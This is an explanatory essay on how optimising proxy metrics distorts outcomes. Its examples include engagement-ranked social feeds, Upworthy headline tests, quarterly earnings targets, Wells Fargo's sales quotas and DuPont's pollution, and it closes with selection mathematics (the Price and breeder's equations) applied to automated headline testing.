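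Facebook's researchers reported that publishers and political parties were adapting to the new ranking. One party in Poland told them that the change had pushed its posts from about half negative to 80% negative. The party had a reason to blame the algorithm, but it was also admitting to its own conduct, and parties elsewhere in Europe made similar complaints. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that posts with many angry-face reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

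Among other changes, Facebook stopped boosting posts about politics and health that its model expected to be reshared in long chains. According to an internal memo from April 2020, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend this change to other topics if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions. Facebook had introduced that measure to serve users, but by then it had become a reason not to fix a problem that staff had traced to it.

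Facebook also cut the weight of the angry reaction in stages, from five times that of a like to zero in September 2020. *The Washington Post* reported in October 2021 that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and that their activity didn't fall. If that is right, rewarding angry reactions had spread more of this content without increasing engagement. In August 2021 the company said it would give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

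Haugen chose which documents to take, and Facebook disputed the conclusions that newspapers drew from them. The point values and the dates of the changes are reliable. It is much less certain whether the 2018 ranking made public debate angrier, because Facebook introduced it everywhere and other things also changed in those years.

### Twelve thousand headline tests

The best public source on what clicks select for is Upworthy, an American website that became famous for headlines designed to spread on social media. It tested several headlines for every article by showing them to visitors at random, much like the invented bus example. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the results of 32,487 tests from 2013 to 2015 in *The Upworthy Research Archive*.

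Software assigned the headlines and counted the clicks, but editors wrote the candidates, decided when to stop a test and picked the winner, sometimes passing over the headline with the most clicks. The archive is therefore better evidence of what a fully automated process would have favoured than of what Upworthy published.

In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed 12,448 of the tests, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. They counted positive and negative words using a standard dictionary and compared only headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The site advertised itself as a positive news outlet.

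The 2.3% increase is relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one negative word adds about three clicks per 10,000 viewers. A typical headline in the study had about 3,800 viewers and 52 clicks. If two headlines differed only by one negative word, the more negative one would win about 55% of tests, and most of the other results would be due to chance. That win rate is much lower than the 70% in the invented example of vague headlines. An editor would not notice the effect in a single test, but a program that ran thousands of tests and reused the winners would slowly accumulate negative words.

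The kind of negativity also mattered. Words associated with sadness raised clicks, words associated with fear lowered them, and words associated with anger made no clear difference. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people share angry posts partly for an audience, while clicks are private. If so, ranking by shares might favour different content from ranking by clicks.

Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced the main result from the same data. When they used language models to judge the meaning of whole headlines instead of counting words, negativity still raised clicks, but positivity no longer lowered them. However, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Author Correction* that a technical fault had probably prevented proper randomisation in 22% of the archive's tests, and advised researchers to exclude those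 tests. Robertson and colleagues had published their study before this warning. There is no obvious reason why the fault would have favoured negative headlines, but repeating the analysis without the affected tests would be a more reliable check.

The Upworthy findings may not hold for news in general. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a preprint, draws on headline tests from 398 news platforms around the world and finds no average effect of negative wording. Negative headlines did well on some platforms and badly on others. The preprint's experiments suggest that readers who want credible information take emotional negativity as a sign of manipulation, while readers who want entertainment may find it appealing. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) found that negative news posts in six countries received fewer reactions than other posts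 and no more shares overall. It compares different stories, so it is weaker evidence of cause than a headline test. The evidence doesn't support "negativity sells" as a law, and an automated process will select for whatever works on its own audience, whether or not that is negative.

Exploits can also become less effective over time. Upworthy's later stories had markedly lower click rates than its early ones, and Robertson and colleagues think this may be because the headline style was no longer novel. By then other publishers had copied it. In 2015 an Upworthy co-founder said "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year", and in 2016 Facebook changed its feed to show fewer headlines of that type.

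### What Twitter selected, and what users said they wanted

The Upworthy tests measured clicks but not whether readers were glad to have clicked. To learn what users thought of the tweets they were shown, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and collected two sets of tweets for each of them. One set contained the first ten tweets that the ranking program would have shown, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, without seeing which set each came from.

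The tweets the program chose expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets ordinarily differ from one another). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers reported feeling worse about their political opponents after reading the program's choices.

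Participants said they wanted to see tweets like those chosen by Twitter's ranking program slightly more than tweets like those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. Hostility may have raised a post's score while lowering its value to users. Part of the gap could also have arisen because the ranked feed included posts from accounts that users hadn't chosen to follow.

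In Twitter's internal experiments, people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so ranking improved the proxy metric.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a remedy. From the twenty or so tweets in each user's two sets, they picked the ten that the user had rated most highly. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the program's choices. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People apparently dislike abuse mainly when they are its target, so a feed built from their stated wishes might become more of an echo chamber. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem. The test had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, whereas a real platform could search a much larger pool for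 civil posts by opponents.

The audit compares what two feeds contained at one moment, so it cannot show lasting effects on users. It may also understate the program's influence on content, because if people had already learned from the ranking to write angrier tweets, the chronological feed would contain those too.

### Did the ranking change what people think?

In the largest experiment on attitudes, switching users from the normal ranked feed to a chronological one did not measurably change their political attitudes or their dislike of the other party, even after three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes how Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to switch a random sample of consenting users during the 2020 US election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, which confirms that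 the ranked feed kept people there longer, as intended. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook.

This is good evidence that switching off the ranking for one person for a few months does little to that person's politics, but it isn't evidence that the ranking never mattered. The participants had been using ranked feeds for years, and everyone they followed was still writing for a ranked feed. Chronological order also changed several things at once, and the effects of less incivility and more untrustworthy news could have cancelled out.

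In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed just one kind of content in participants' feeds on X (formerly Twitter). A browser extension intercepted and rearranged each feed in about three seconds, so they didn't need the platform's cooperation. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds.

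In the reduction experiment, which had 727 participants, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. In the other experiment, which had 529, those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate shifts of this size to about three years of the long-run change in American partisan feeling. That comparison makes a small shift sound large, and the range of uncertainty around each result nearly reaches zero. But the effects went in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. Participants also reported less anger while scrolling if they saw fewer hostile posts, and more if they saw more, though this effect had faded by the final survey.

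Removing hostile posts had no detectable effect on time spent, likes or reshares. Platforms may therefore be able to change a feed without losing users, though a larger study might find a small decrease in engagement. Within the feeds, hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, which counts against the view that engagement ranking favours hostility. One possible explanation is that the ranking program had already selected all of these posts for engagement. If it selects moderate posts only when they are unusually interesting, they will perform about as well as the hostile posts users see, even if hostility helped some of those posts get selected.

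In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether switching a ranked feed on and switching it off have equal and opposite effects. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American X users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand.

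Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased users' engagement and moved their opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. These users were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one produced no comparable change. Neither switch affected party identification or dislike of the other party.

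Changes in whom users followed may explain why switching the ranking on and switching it off had different effects. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets, and people exposed to it began to follow conservative activists. They kept following them after the ranking was switched off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect, since their experiment only switched a ranking off.

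However, the X experiment compares the whole of X's program with a chronological feed, so it doesn't isolate the effect of selecting for engagement. The program could favour conservative posts because they attract engagement, because of other choices by the company, or both. The results for switching the program on also come from about 1,200 people who had opted out of the default feed and may differ from ordinary users.

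None of these experiments can measure what happens when a platform changes the ranking for everybody and creators adapt. A researcher can change one user's feed, but the posts in it still come from the same population of writers. To measure that effect, a platform would have to run different rankings in separate communities long enough for people to learn what each ranking rewards.

### Courts and addictive design

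Lawsuits in the United States have turned to features that keep people on a platform regardless of what it shows them. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman who had begun using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Hindustan Times reported in *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* that her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this amounts to alleging that the companies had raised p.

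The judge told jurors to disregard the posts and videos themselves, because a 1996 law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, shields internet companies from liability for what users publish. So the jury did not decide whether ranking by engagement had selected harmful content. The plaintiff had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her depression and other problems, not that the platforms were the sole cause. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life, and YouTube said that she had watched its short videos for an average of one minute a day.

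According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury was not unanimous. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial. On a different kind of claim, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta a day earlier to pay $375 million for violating the state's child exploitation laws.

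The sum in Los Angeles is trivial for companies of this size, but the case was a *bellwether*, a trial that helps the parties in many similar lawsuits judge what their own cases are worth. Meta and Google said they would appeal. In June 2026 a judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost reported in *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

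## What happened when companies were managed to quarterly earnings and sales targets?

A share in a company is worth the cash it will bring its owner over the rest of the company's life. Nobody can observe that, so investors use proxies. In the United States the most closely watched is earnings per share, a quarter's profit divided by the number of shares. Analysts forecast it, and the average of their forecasts, the *consensus*, becomes a target, which a company can miss by as little as a cent.

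Managers know the target, so most of what follows is gaming rather than selection without intent. But the target is an exact number, so economists can compare companies just above it with those just below it.

### Two ways to move a quarter's earnings

A company can raise its reported profit by changing accounting estimates, such as how much of what customers owe will never be paid. If customers owe $100 million and the company lowers its estimate of bad debts from 5% to 4%, it reports an extra $1 million of profit, although the business hasn't changed. If the first estimate was right, the $1 million will come off profit later.

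Managing to quarterly earnings targets can also change the business. American accounting rules deduct most research spending from profit immediately, even if the research won't lead to a product for ten years. A company that postpones $1 million of research therefore reports $1 million more profit before tax this quarter. The harm from the delay comes later, when nobody is likely to connect it with the decision. Research and profit compete for the same money, but only profit counts toward the target, which is the same problem as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content feed.

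Roychowdhury, in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, looked for signs that companies use operating decisions to avoid reporting a loss. One less obvious method is to make more goods than the company can sell. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million and sells 10,000 pumps. If it makes 10,000, each pump is assigned $100 of the fixed costs. If it makes 12,500, each is assigned $80, and the company deducts only $800,000 for the pumps it sold. It reports $200,000 more profit and has 2,500 unsold pumps.

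### The missing small losses

Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, plotted the annual earnings of American companies and found far fewer small losses than small profits. If earnings reflected only how business had gone, the two should be about equally common. They found the same pattern around the previous year's earnings. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies facing a small loss adjusted their earnings to report a profit, and that 8% to 12% of those facing a small decrease did so to report an increase.

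The method cannot identify which companies did this, or how. Durtschi and Easton argued in 2005 and 2009 that the gap was an artefact of researchers dividing earnings by company size and dropping some companies from the sample. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, replied that the critics' design hid the gap because it used the same interval of earnings for every company, although a large company can shift its profit by far more dollars than a small one can. When the intervals grew with company size, the gap reappeared in the three largest size quartiles, but the evidence for the smallest was inconclusive.

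Burgstahler was defending his own finding, but independent evidence supports it. Another team found that the gap at zero disappeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts following the fraud at Enron. The statistical quirks that supposedly created the gap were still in the data. Deliberate management is therefore the better explanation for the earlier gap, and its disappearance suggests that enforcement can weaken an exploit. Companies may have shifted some of their effort to other targets, such as analysts' consensus forecasts.

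### What finance executives said they would do

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal asked 401 financial executives what their companies might do if earnings looked likely to fall short of a target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said they might cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said they might delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value, and only 8% said they might alter accounting assumptions. In a separate question, 78% said they would give up some economic value to make earnings smoother.

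Executives' preference for changing business decisions over adjusting the accounts looks perverse. Cutting maintenance can damage the company, while adjusting an estimate of bad debts mostly moves profit from one year to another. One executive explained that auditors can second-guess accounting but can't easily challenge an ordinary business decision. The survey took place soon after the Enron scandal, when accounting tricks were dangerous to use and embarrassing to admit. Scrutiny of accounting may therefore have made more harmful ways of meeting targets, such as cutting maintenance, relatively attractive.

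The survey also described a project that would add value, returning 16% a year to a company with a 12% cost of capital, but would lower this quarter's earnings by ten cents a share. The consensus forecast was $1.90 a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average stated chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
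| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The fall from 80% to 59% is what you would expect if executives cared about hitting the target. The last row is harder to explain. A company that will miss the target by fifty cents anyway has little reason to turn down a good project to meet it, and Graham and colleagues had expected more executives to accept the project. Perhaps executives with poor earnings are reluctant to lower them further even without a target. If so, that reluctance may also explain some of the fall from 80% to 59%.

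Only about one in ten of the people approached took part, and the questions were hypothetical. But executives have little reason to exaggerate how much value they would destroy, so the true figures could be higher.

Many managers thought that stretching to meet an earnings target was a lesser evil than missing it. Investors assume that almost any company can find an extra cent or two of earnings per share if it tries, so they take a narrow miss as a sign of hidden trouble. An honest company that falls one cent short then looks worse than it is. Once most companies stretch to meet the target, each has to do the same just to look normal, even if all of them would prefer to stop.

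### When the chief executive's shares vest

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) uses the timing of chief executives' pay to study what they actually do. Chief executives receive much of their pay in shares and options that they can't sell or use until they *vest*, usually after several years. Many executives then sell some of their shares, and an executive who is about to sell has a strong reason to care about this quarter's share price. The board usually set the vesting date years earlier, so the date is unlikely to depend on how good the company's current investment opportunities are.

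In quarters when unusually large amounts of chief executives' equity vested, investment grew more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in vesting equity was associated with a decline in the growth of research and capital spending equal to 0.2% of the company's assets at an annual rate, or 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance in those quarters, and chief executives concentrated their share sales in a short period right after it. Earnings were more likely to beat the consensus forecast by a narrow margin, but no more likely to beat it by a wide one.

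There are two possible explanations other than short-termism. Chief executives may tend to overinvest, so that worrying about the share price makes them cut waste. Or boards may schedule vesting for times when they expect fewer good projects. Edmans and colleagues found the same result using only shares granted at least two years before, which boards could hardly have timed to a particular bad quarter. They also found no improvement in costs or sales growth, which a general drive against waste might have produced. These tests make short-termism more likely but don't prove it, because nobody can observe what the cancelled projects would have earned.

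A follow-up, *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019), acknowledges that difficulty and examines decisions whose results are easier to trace. Vesting also coincided with more share buybacks and acquisitions, and shareholders' returns were worse in the years after those deals.

### Who loses?

Pressure to meet earnings targets may benefit shareholders overall. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, found that companies that just met Wall Street forecasts had lower growth in research spending and less innovation afterwards, while managers who just missed received lower pay. In his model of the economy, managers have interests of their own, and earnings targets discipline them. This raises the value of a typical company by about 1%, even though it also distorts research.

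The public does worse, although an investor could conclude from Terry's estimates that quarterly targets work. Other companies learn from a firm's discoveries without paying for them, so research is worth more to society than to the firm that funds it. Terry estimates that short-termism slows economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers social welfare by about 1%. After fifty years at that rate, the economy would be about 2.5% smaller than it could have been. The loss is modest, and the estimate depends on the model as well as the data.

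American companies have not stopped investing in the future. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* reports that research spending had reached an all-time high and that investors were paying historically high prices relative to current earnings. Pressure to meet quarterly targets can still keep research spending below its best level, even as it grows for other reasons.

### Would fewer reports help?

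In "Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia", a 2018 paper in *The Accounting Review*, Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam tested whether companies invest less when they report results more often. Between 1950 and 1970, American companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports, at different times. Companies that began to report more often reduced their investment substantially compared with companies whose schedule did not change.

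Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal found something different in Britain, which required quarterly updates from 2007 to 2014. Companies that had to start reporting quarterly did not invest noticeably less than companies that already did so by choice, but they issued more forecasts and more analysts followed them. By the end of 2015, fewer than 10% of companies had stopped quarterly reporting, and those that stopped did not raise their investment.

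The two results are compatible. Many of the British updates briefly described how business was going without giving an earnings figure, so they gave managers less of a target. In the 1950s, fewer analysts covered American companies and there was less other news about them, so each new report may have mattered more. The British study is closer to present conditions, although the American one better matches what people mean when they complain about quarterly earnings.

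In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, proposed letting companies replace their quarterly reports with a single half-yearly one on a new Form 10-S. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) lists the proposed rule and notes that the commission was still posting many public comments. The rule was still a proposal in late November, according to *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) by the law firm A&O Shearman, which expects the SEC to finalize some of its reforms in early 2027. By that November the audit regulator had proposed a matching change to its own rules, as Corso (2026) reported in *PCAOB Floats Change That Could Aid Semiannual Reporting*.

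According to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*, when the SEC last asked about reporting frequency, in 2018, investors generally wanted to keep quarterly reports, while many companies favoured half-yearly ones but accepted that investors value the quarterly figures. Four Wharton academics argue in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC's new proposal to make half-yearly reporting optional overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

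The change may matter less than either side expects. Mondaq's *SEC Releases Semi-Annual Reporting Proposal* notes that companies could still announce results every quarter, and the British experience suggests that most would. If they did, quarterly consensus forecasts would continue even without the quarterly form.

### Wells Fargo's cross-selling

Sales targets reach everyone in a company, whereas earnings targets mostly affect decisions near the top. Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, judged its branches by *cross-selling*, the number of products such as current accounts, savings accounts and credit cards that each household held. This was a reasonable measure because customers who choose to keep several products with one bank tend to be satisfied, profitable and unlikely to leave. The bank reported the average number of products per household to investors, and its slogan was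 "eight is great" when that average was about six.

The bank's independent directors reported in April 2017 that managers set sales plans for each branch, ranked branches and districts against each other, and pressed staff about their numbers every day. Some managers called these "50/50" plans because they expected only half the regions to meet them, and employees who fell behind feared for their jobs.

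According to a consent order that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued in September 2016, Wells Fargo employees opened accounts without asking customers and moved customers' money into them so that the accounts would count toward sales targets. They also applied for credit cards in customers' names and enrolled people in online banking with invented email addresses. The bank's own analysis identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit card applications that customers might not have authorised. In 2017, a review covering more years raised the total to about 3.5 million. Both counts may include some genuine accounts.

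The accounts brought the bank almost no revenue. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts in the first analysis had incurred fees, totaling roughly $2 million, and the cards had produced about $400,000 more. That is little more than a dollar for each of the 2.1 million accounts and applications. They were valuable because they raised the ratio, which pay and job security depended on.

Wells Fargo had known for years that some of its staff were cheating, and it treated them as bad employees. According to the Justice Department's 2020 statement of facts, which the bank accepted, it referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed more than 5,300 from 2011 to 2016. But the quotas stayed, so their replacements faced the same pressure to cheat. Honest employees who missed their numbers also left or lost their jobs, while managers whose branches did well were promoted, so the bank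 was still selecting for high sales figures even as it punished cheating.

Wells Fargo's own data contained a warning sign. According to the directors' report, the share of new accounts that customers put money into fell as the sales goals rose and recovered once the bank lowered them. Anyone who had compared the two could have seen that sales were becoming a worse proxy for what the bank wanted, even without catching any employee cheating. The bank abolished product sales goals for its branches in October 2016.

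The bank first paid $185 million in penalties. Of this, $100 million went to the consumer bureau, $50 million to Los Angeles, whose city attorney had sued, and $35 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator. In February 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. That sum included $500 million for investors, because the SEC found that the bank had misled them about cross-selling. John Stumpf, the former chief executive, paid $17.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from banking.

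The most unusual penalty was a limit on growth. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its risk management. The Federal Reserve was also responding to other abuses discovered by then. It removed the limit on 3 June 2025.

### Profit as the score

The fake accounts cost Wells Fargo far more than they earned. This fits John and colleagues' point that a company will eventually suffer if its internal targets drift too far from profit. But profit is then the score in a larger selection process, in which market competition determines which companies survive.

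Armen Alchian described that process in 1950, in "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory". He argued that companies that cover their costs survive and the rest close, whatever their managers intended: "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." Economists therefore didn't need their usual assumption that companies try to maximise profit, and under real uncertainty nobody knows which decision will maximise it.

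He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be driving the next day. In the same way, an economist can sometimes predict which business practices will spread without knowing why anyone adopted them. Practices also spread because companies imitate successful rivals, often without knowing which of the rival's habits made the money. The argument would apply equally to a business run by software.

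In 1964 Sidney Winter objected that selection can spread a practice only if it is heritable, and a company that makes money one year may behave differently the next. Routines such as pay schemes and sales quotas are often heritable, because they outlast the people who introduced them. But companies change their routines much more freely than animals change their genes, so selection is slower and less reliable than in the example of the travellers.

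Profit is a good proxy in some ways, because a company generally earns it by making something people value at more than it costs to produce. But profit includes only the costs the company has to pay. If the company passes a cost on to somebody else, its profit rises, and a market that selects on profit will favour it over a competitor that doesn't.

### The DuPont case

Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales studied an example in their 2017 working paper "Is Pollution Value-Maximizing? The DuPont Case". DuPont used the chemical PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. For decades it released C8 into the air and the Ohio River, and the chemical got into local drinking water. An independent scientific panel later found probable links between C8 and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer.

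The case is unusually well documented because lawsuits made DuPont's internal papers public. They show that the company knew in 1984 that C8 was in the local water, and that its managers met that year to discuss ways to reduce the emissions but rejected them. The harm eventually cost DuPont around a billion dollars. Shapira and Zingales use the documents to rule out ignorance, bad luck and bad governance as explanations. They calculate that polluting was more profitable in 1984 as long as the chance of getting caught was below about 19%, even though it was very harmful to society.

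A billion-dollar bill might not deter DuPont, because the company would have to pay only if it got caught, and only decades later. Suppose a company discounts future money at 8% a year. A billion-dollar bill due in 33 years then counts as about $80 million today. With a one-in-five chance of having to pay, the expected cost is about $16 million, so the company would refuse to spend $20 million on prevention. These numbers are illustrative, but the same calculation applies to any harm that stays hidden for long enough. In the model by Beale and colleagues, the estimated return left out the cost of later punishment, whereas here a company could include that cost correctly and still choose to pollute.

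The calculation also depends on what managers believed. Shapira and Zingales know what happened later, but the managers in 1984 had to guess how likely discovery was and how much it might cost. The documents show what DuPont knew and decided more clearly than they show any single calculation its managers made.

Defenders of markets reasonably reply that the law can make companies pay for the harm they cause, so that harm lowers profit and the market selects against it. Competition helps too, since customers, employees and investors can leave a company that treats them badly. DuPont did eventually pay, and in 2006 it and seven other companies agreed with the US government to work towards eliminating C8 by 2015.

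Liability works fully, though, only if damages make up for the harms that nobody discovers. If victims find out about one harm in five, damages have to be five times the harm before an average polluter loses as much as it costs others. Shapira and Zingales argue that liability, regulation and reputation all failed partly because the company controlled most of the information about what it was doing. Competition helped even less. Most of the people who bought the pans didn't drink the water, and a rival that paid to destroy its C8 would have had higher costs and nothing extra to offer its customers.

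## How does the error build up when selection repeats over generations?

The news site's best headline out of 10,000 scored 5.45, but about half of that was luck. If the program copies it word for word, the copy will score about 2.72 on average, because it doesn't inherit the luck. The next winner's score will also be too high, but by no more than this one's, so the error from fresh measurement noise recurs in every generation without accumulating.

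The error from a stable flaw in the evaluator does accumulate. The false hint about the reader's own bus adds 6 points to every copy of the headline, and to copies of those copies, for as long as the program counts clicks. *The Price Equation Program* makes the same distinction for living things by dividing differences in reproductive success into a part due to an inherited gene and a part due to the environment. Only the inherited part carries over to the next generation.

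### The Price equation

George Price, an American who worked on evolution in London, published a general formula for this in 1970:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is any trait you can express as a number, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next. A candidate's w is the number of copies it leaves, divided by the average number. The selection term, Cov(w, z), is the covariance of w and z. It is positive if candidates with more of the trait leave more copies and negative if they leave fewer. In the transmission term, E(wΔz), Δz is the difference in the trait between a candidate and its copies, and E is the average over all candidates. Multiplying by w gives more weight to candidates with more copies. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* describes transmission as the change due to "offspring not perfectly resembling their parents".

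In the earlier example of selection without intent, 10% of the headlines were vague, and vague headlines beat plain ones 70% of the time. Let z be 1 for a vague headline and 0 for a plain one. A vague headline leaves 1.36 times the average number of copies, and a plain one leaves 0.96 times. The covariance between z and the number of copies relative to the average is 0.036, so the vague share rises by 3.6 percentage points, to 13.6%.

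That assumes exact copying. Suppose instead that the program rewrites each winner slightly and, in one vague copy out of ten, happens to restore the missing detail. The transmission term is then -1.4 points, and the share of vague headlines rises only to 12.2%. If the program restored the detail in about 26% of vague copies, the two terms would cancel, and the share would stay at 10% even though vague headlines kept winning.

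The equation also applies to traits that nobody measures. Suppose a plain headline scores 10 points for usefulness to readers and a vague one scores 4. If headlines are copied exactly, average usefulness falls from 9.4 to about 9.2 in one generation, because the vague ones leave more copies.

Price's equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any population. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* notes that it covers learning and culture as well as genes. But it can't forecast the tenth generation from the first unless you know how the covariance will change between them.

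### The breeder's equation and the trait nobody measures

Breeders make forecasts with a simpler formula, R = h²S. S is the selection differential, or how far the chosen parents' average lies above the population's. R is the response, the improvement in their offspring. The heritability h² is roughly the share of the variation in a trait that parents pass on.

An imaginary tomato breeder weighs each plant's crop but never tastes it. Her plants yield 4 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kg, and yield has a heritability of 0.4. She crosses the top 10%. On a bell curve, the top 10% average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, a figure breeders call the *selection intensity*. Her chosen plants therefore average about 5.8 kg. Their offspring gain 0.4 × 1.755, or about 0.70 standard deviations, and average 4.7 kg. The rest of the parents' advantage came from good soil and other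 things that offspring don't inherit. Crossing just the top 5% would raise the intensity only to 2.06, according to *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple*.

Flavour changes too if some of the genes that affect yield also affect flavour. The *genetic correlation* measures how closely the inherited parts of two traits vary together. *Genetic Evaluation Weight, Carcass and Stayability in Nellore Females*, a study of cattle, uses the standard formula for the correlated response of an unmeasured trait. The response is the product of the selection intensity, the square roots of the two heritabilities, the genetic correlation and the standard deviation of the unmeasured trait. If flavour has a heritability of 0.3 and a genetic correlation of -0.3 with yield, it falls by about 0.18 standard deviations per generation (1.755 × 0.63 × 0.55 × (-0.3) ≈ -0.18).

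On a tasting scale with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, flavour falls from 60 to 58.2 in one generation. At that rate, it would fall to about 24 after 20 generations, a loss of about 3.6 standard deviations.

She might not detect the decline in flavour by tasting the winners. Suppose sunny spots in the field improve both yield and flavour, so that the non-inherited parts of the two traits have a correlation of 0.3. Yield and flavour then have a slight positive correlation of about 0.09 across the field. The plants she keeps have an above-average flavour score of about 61.6, but their offspring score below average. She could taste every winner and conclude that selecting for yield was good for flavour. Reading the winning headlines is a good check on a single round, but a manager who does so can make the same mistake about the next one.

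The loss in one generation is also hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing it, she would need to taste about 470 plants from each of two successive generations. If she had saved seed from ten generations ago and grew it next to the current crop, about six plants of each would be enough.

### Why the rates change

*Greater climate change adaptation potential in populations of Quercus macrocarpa* applies a version of the breeder's equation to oaks and treats the result as a short-term guide, given the population's current genetic make-up. The loss of 3.6 standard deviations is likewise a projection with everything else held constant, although several other things would change.

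Selection reduces variation because the chosen plants resemble each other in yield, so their offspring differ less than the previous generation did. In the standard model, in which very many genes each have a tiny effect, the gain in yield falls from 0.70 to about 0.61 standard deviations in the second generation. Later, some high-yield versions of genes spread to every plant and no longer cause differences in yield between plants, while mutations slowly add new versions.

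This process also has limits. Flavour can't fall below zero, and a plant that puts too much into fruit may be too weak to set seed, in which case natural selection opposes the breeder's selection.

The genetic correlation can also change, sometimes for the worse. Suppose the breeder notices the decline and starts selecting on both traits, later than she should have. Gene versions that improve both will spread fastest, and soon every plant will have them. The remaining genetic differences will mostly improve one trait at the expense of the other, which makes the correlation more negative and further progress on both traits harder.

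### How an exploit spreads by copying

Yield and flavour change gradually because many genes affect them, but a headline either contains the false hint or doesn't. The error therefore builds up as fast as headlines with the hint replace those without it.

Suppose one headline in 1,000 has the hint, and headlines with it leave 10% more copies per generation than headlines without it. The ratio of headlines with the hint to those without starts at 1 to 999, grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, and reaches 1 to 1 after about 73 generations. If the hint doubles the number of copies instead, this takes about 10 generations.

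| Extra copies per generation | Generations to reach 1% | To reach 10% | To reach half | To reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 233 | 474 | 695 | 915 |
| 10% | 25 | 50 | 73 | 96 |
| 100% | 4 | 7 | 10 | 14 |

With a 10% advantage, the exploit stays below 1% of headlines for the first 24 generations, and later grows from 10% to 90% in 46 generations. An editor who read 100 headlines in generation 10 would have less than a one-in-four chance of seeing it. The time she has to notice it depends on the length of a generation. Seventy-three generations take 73 years for an annual crop, but about three days for a program that runs a round of tests every hour.

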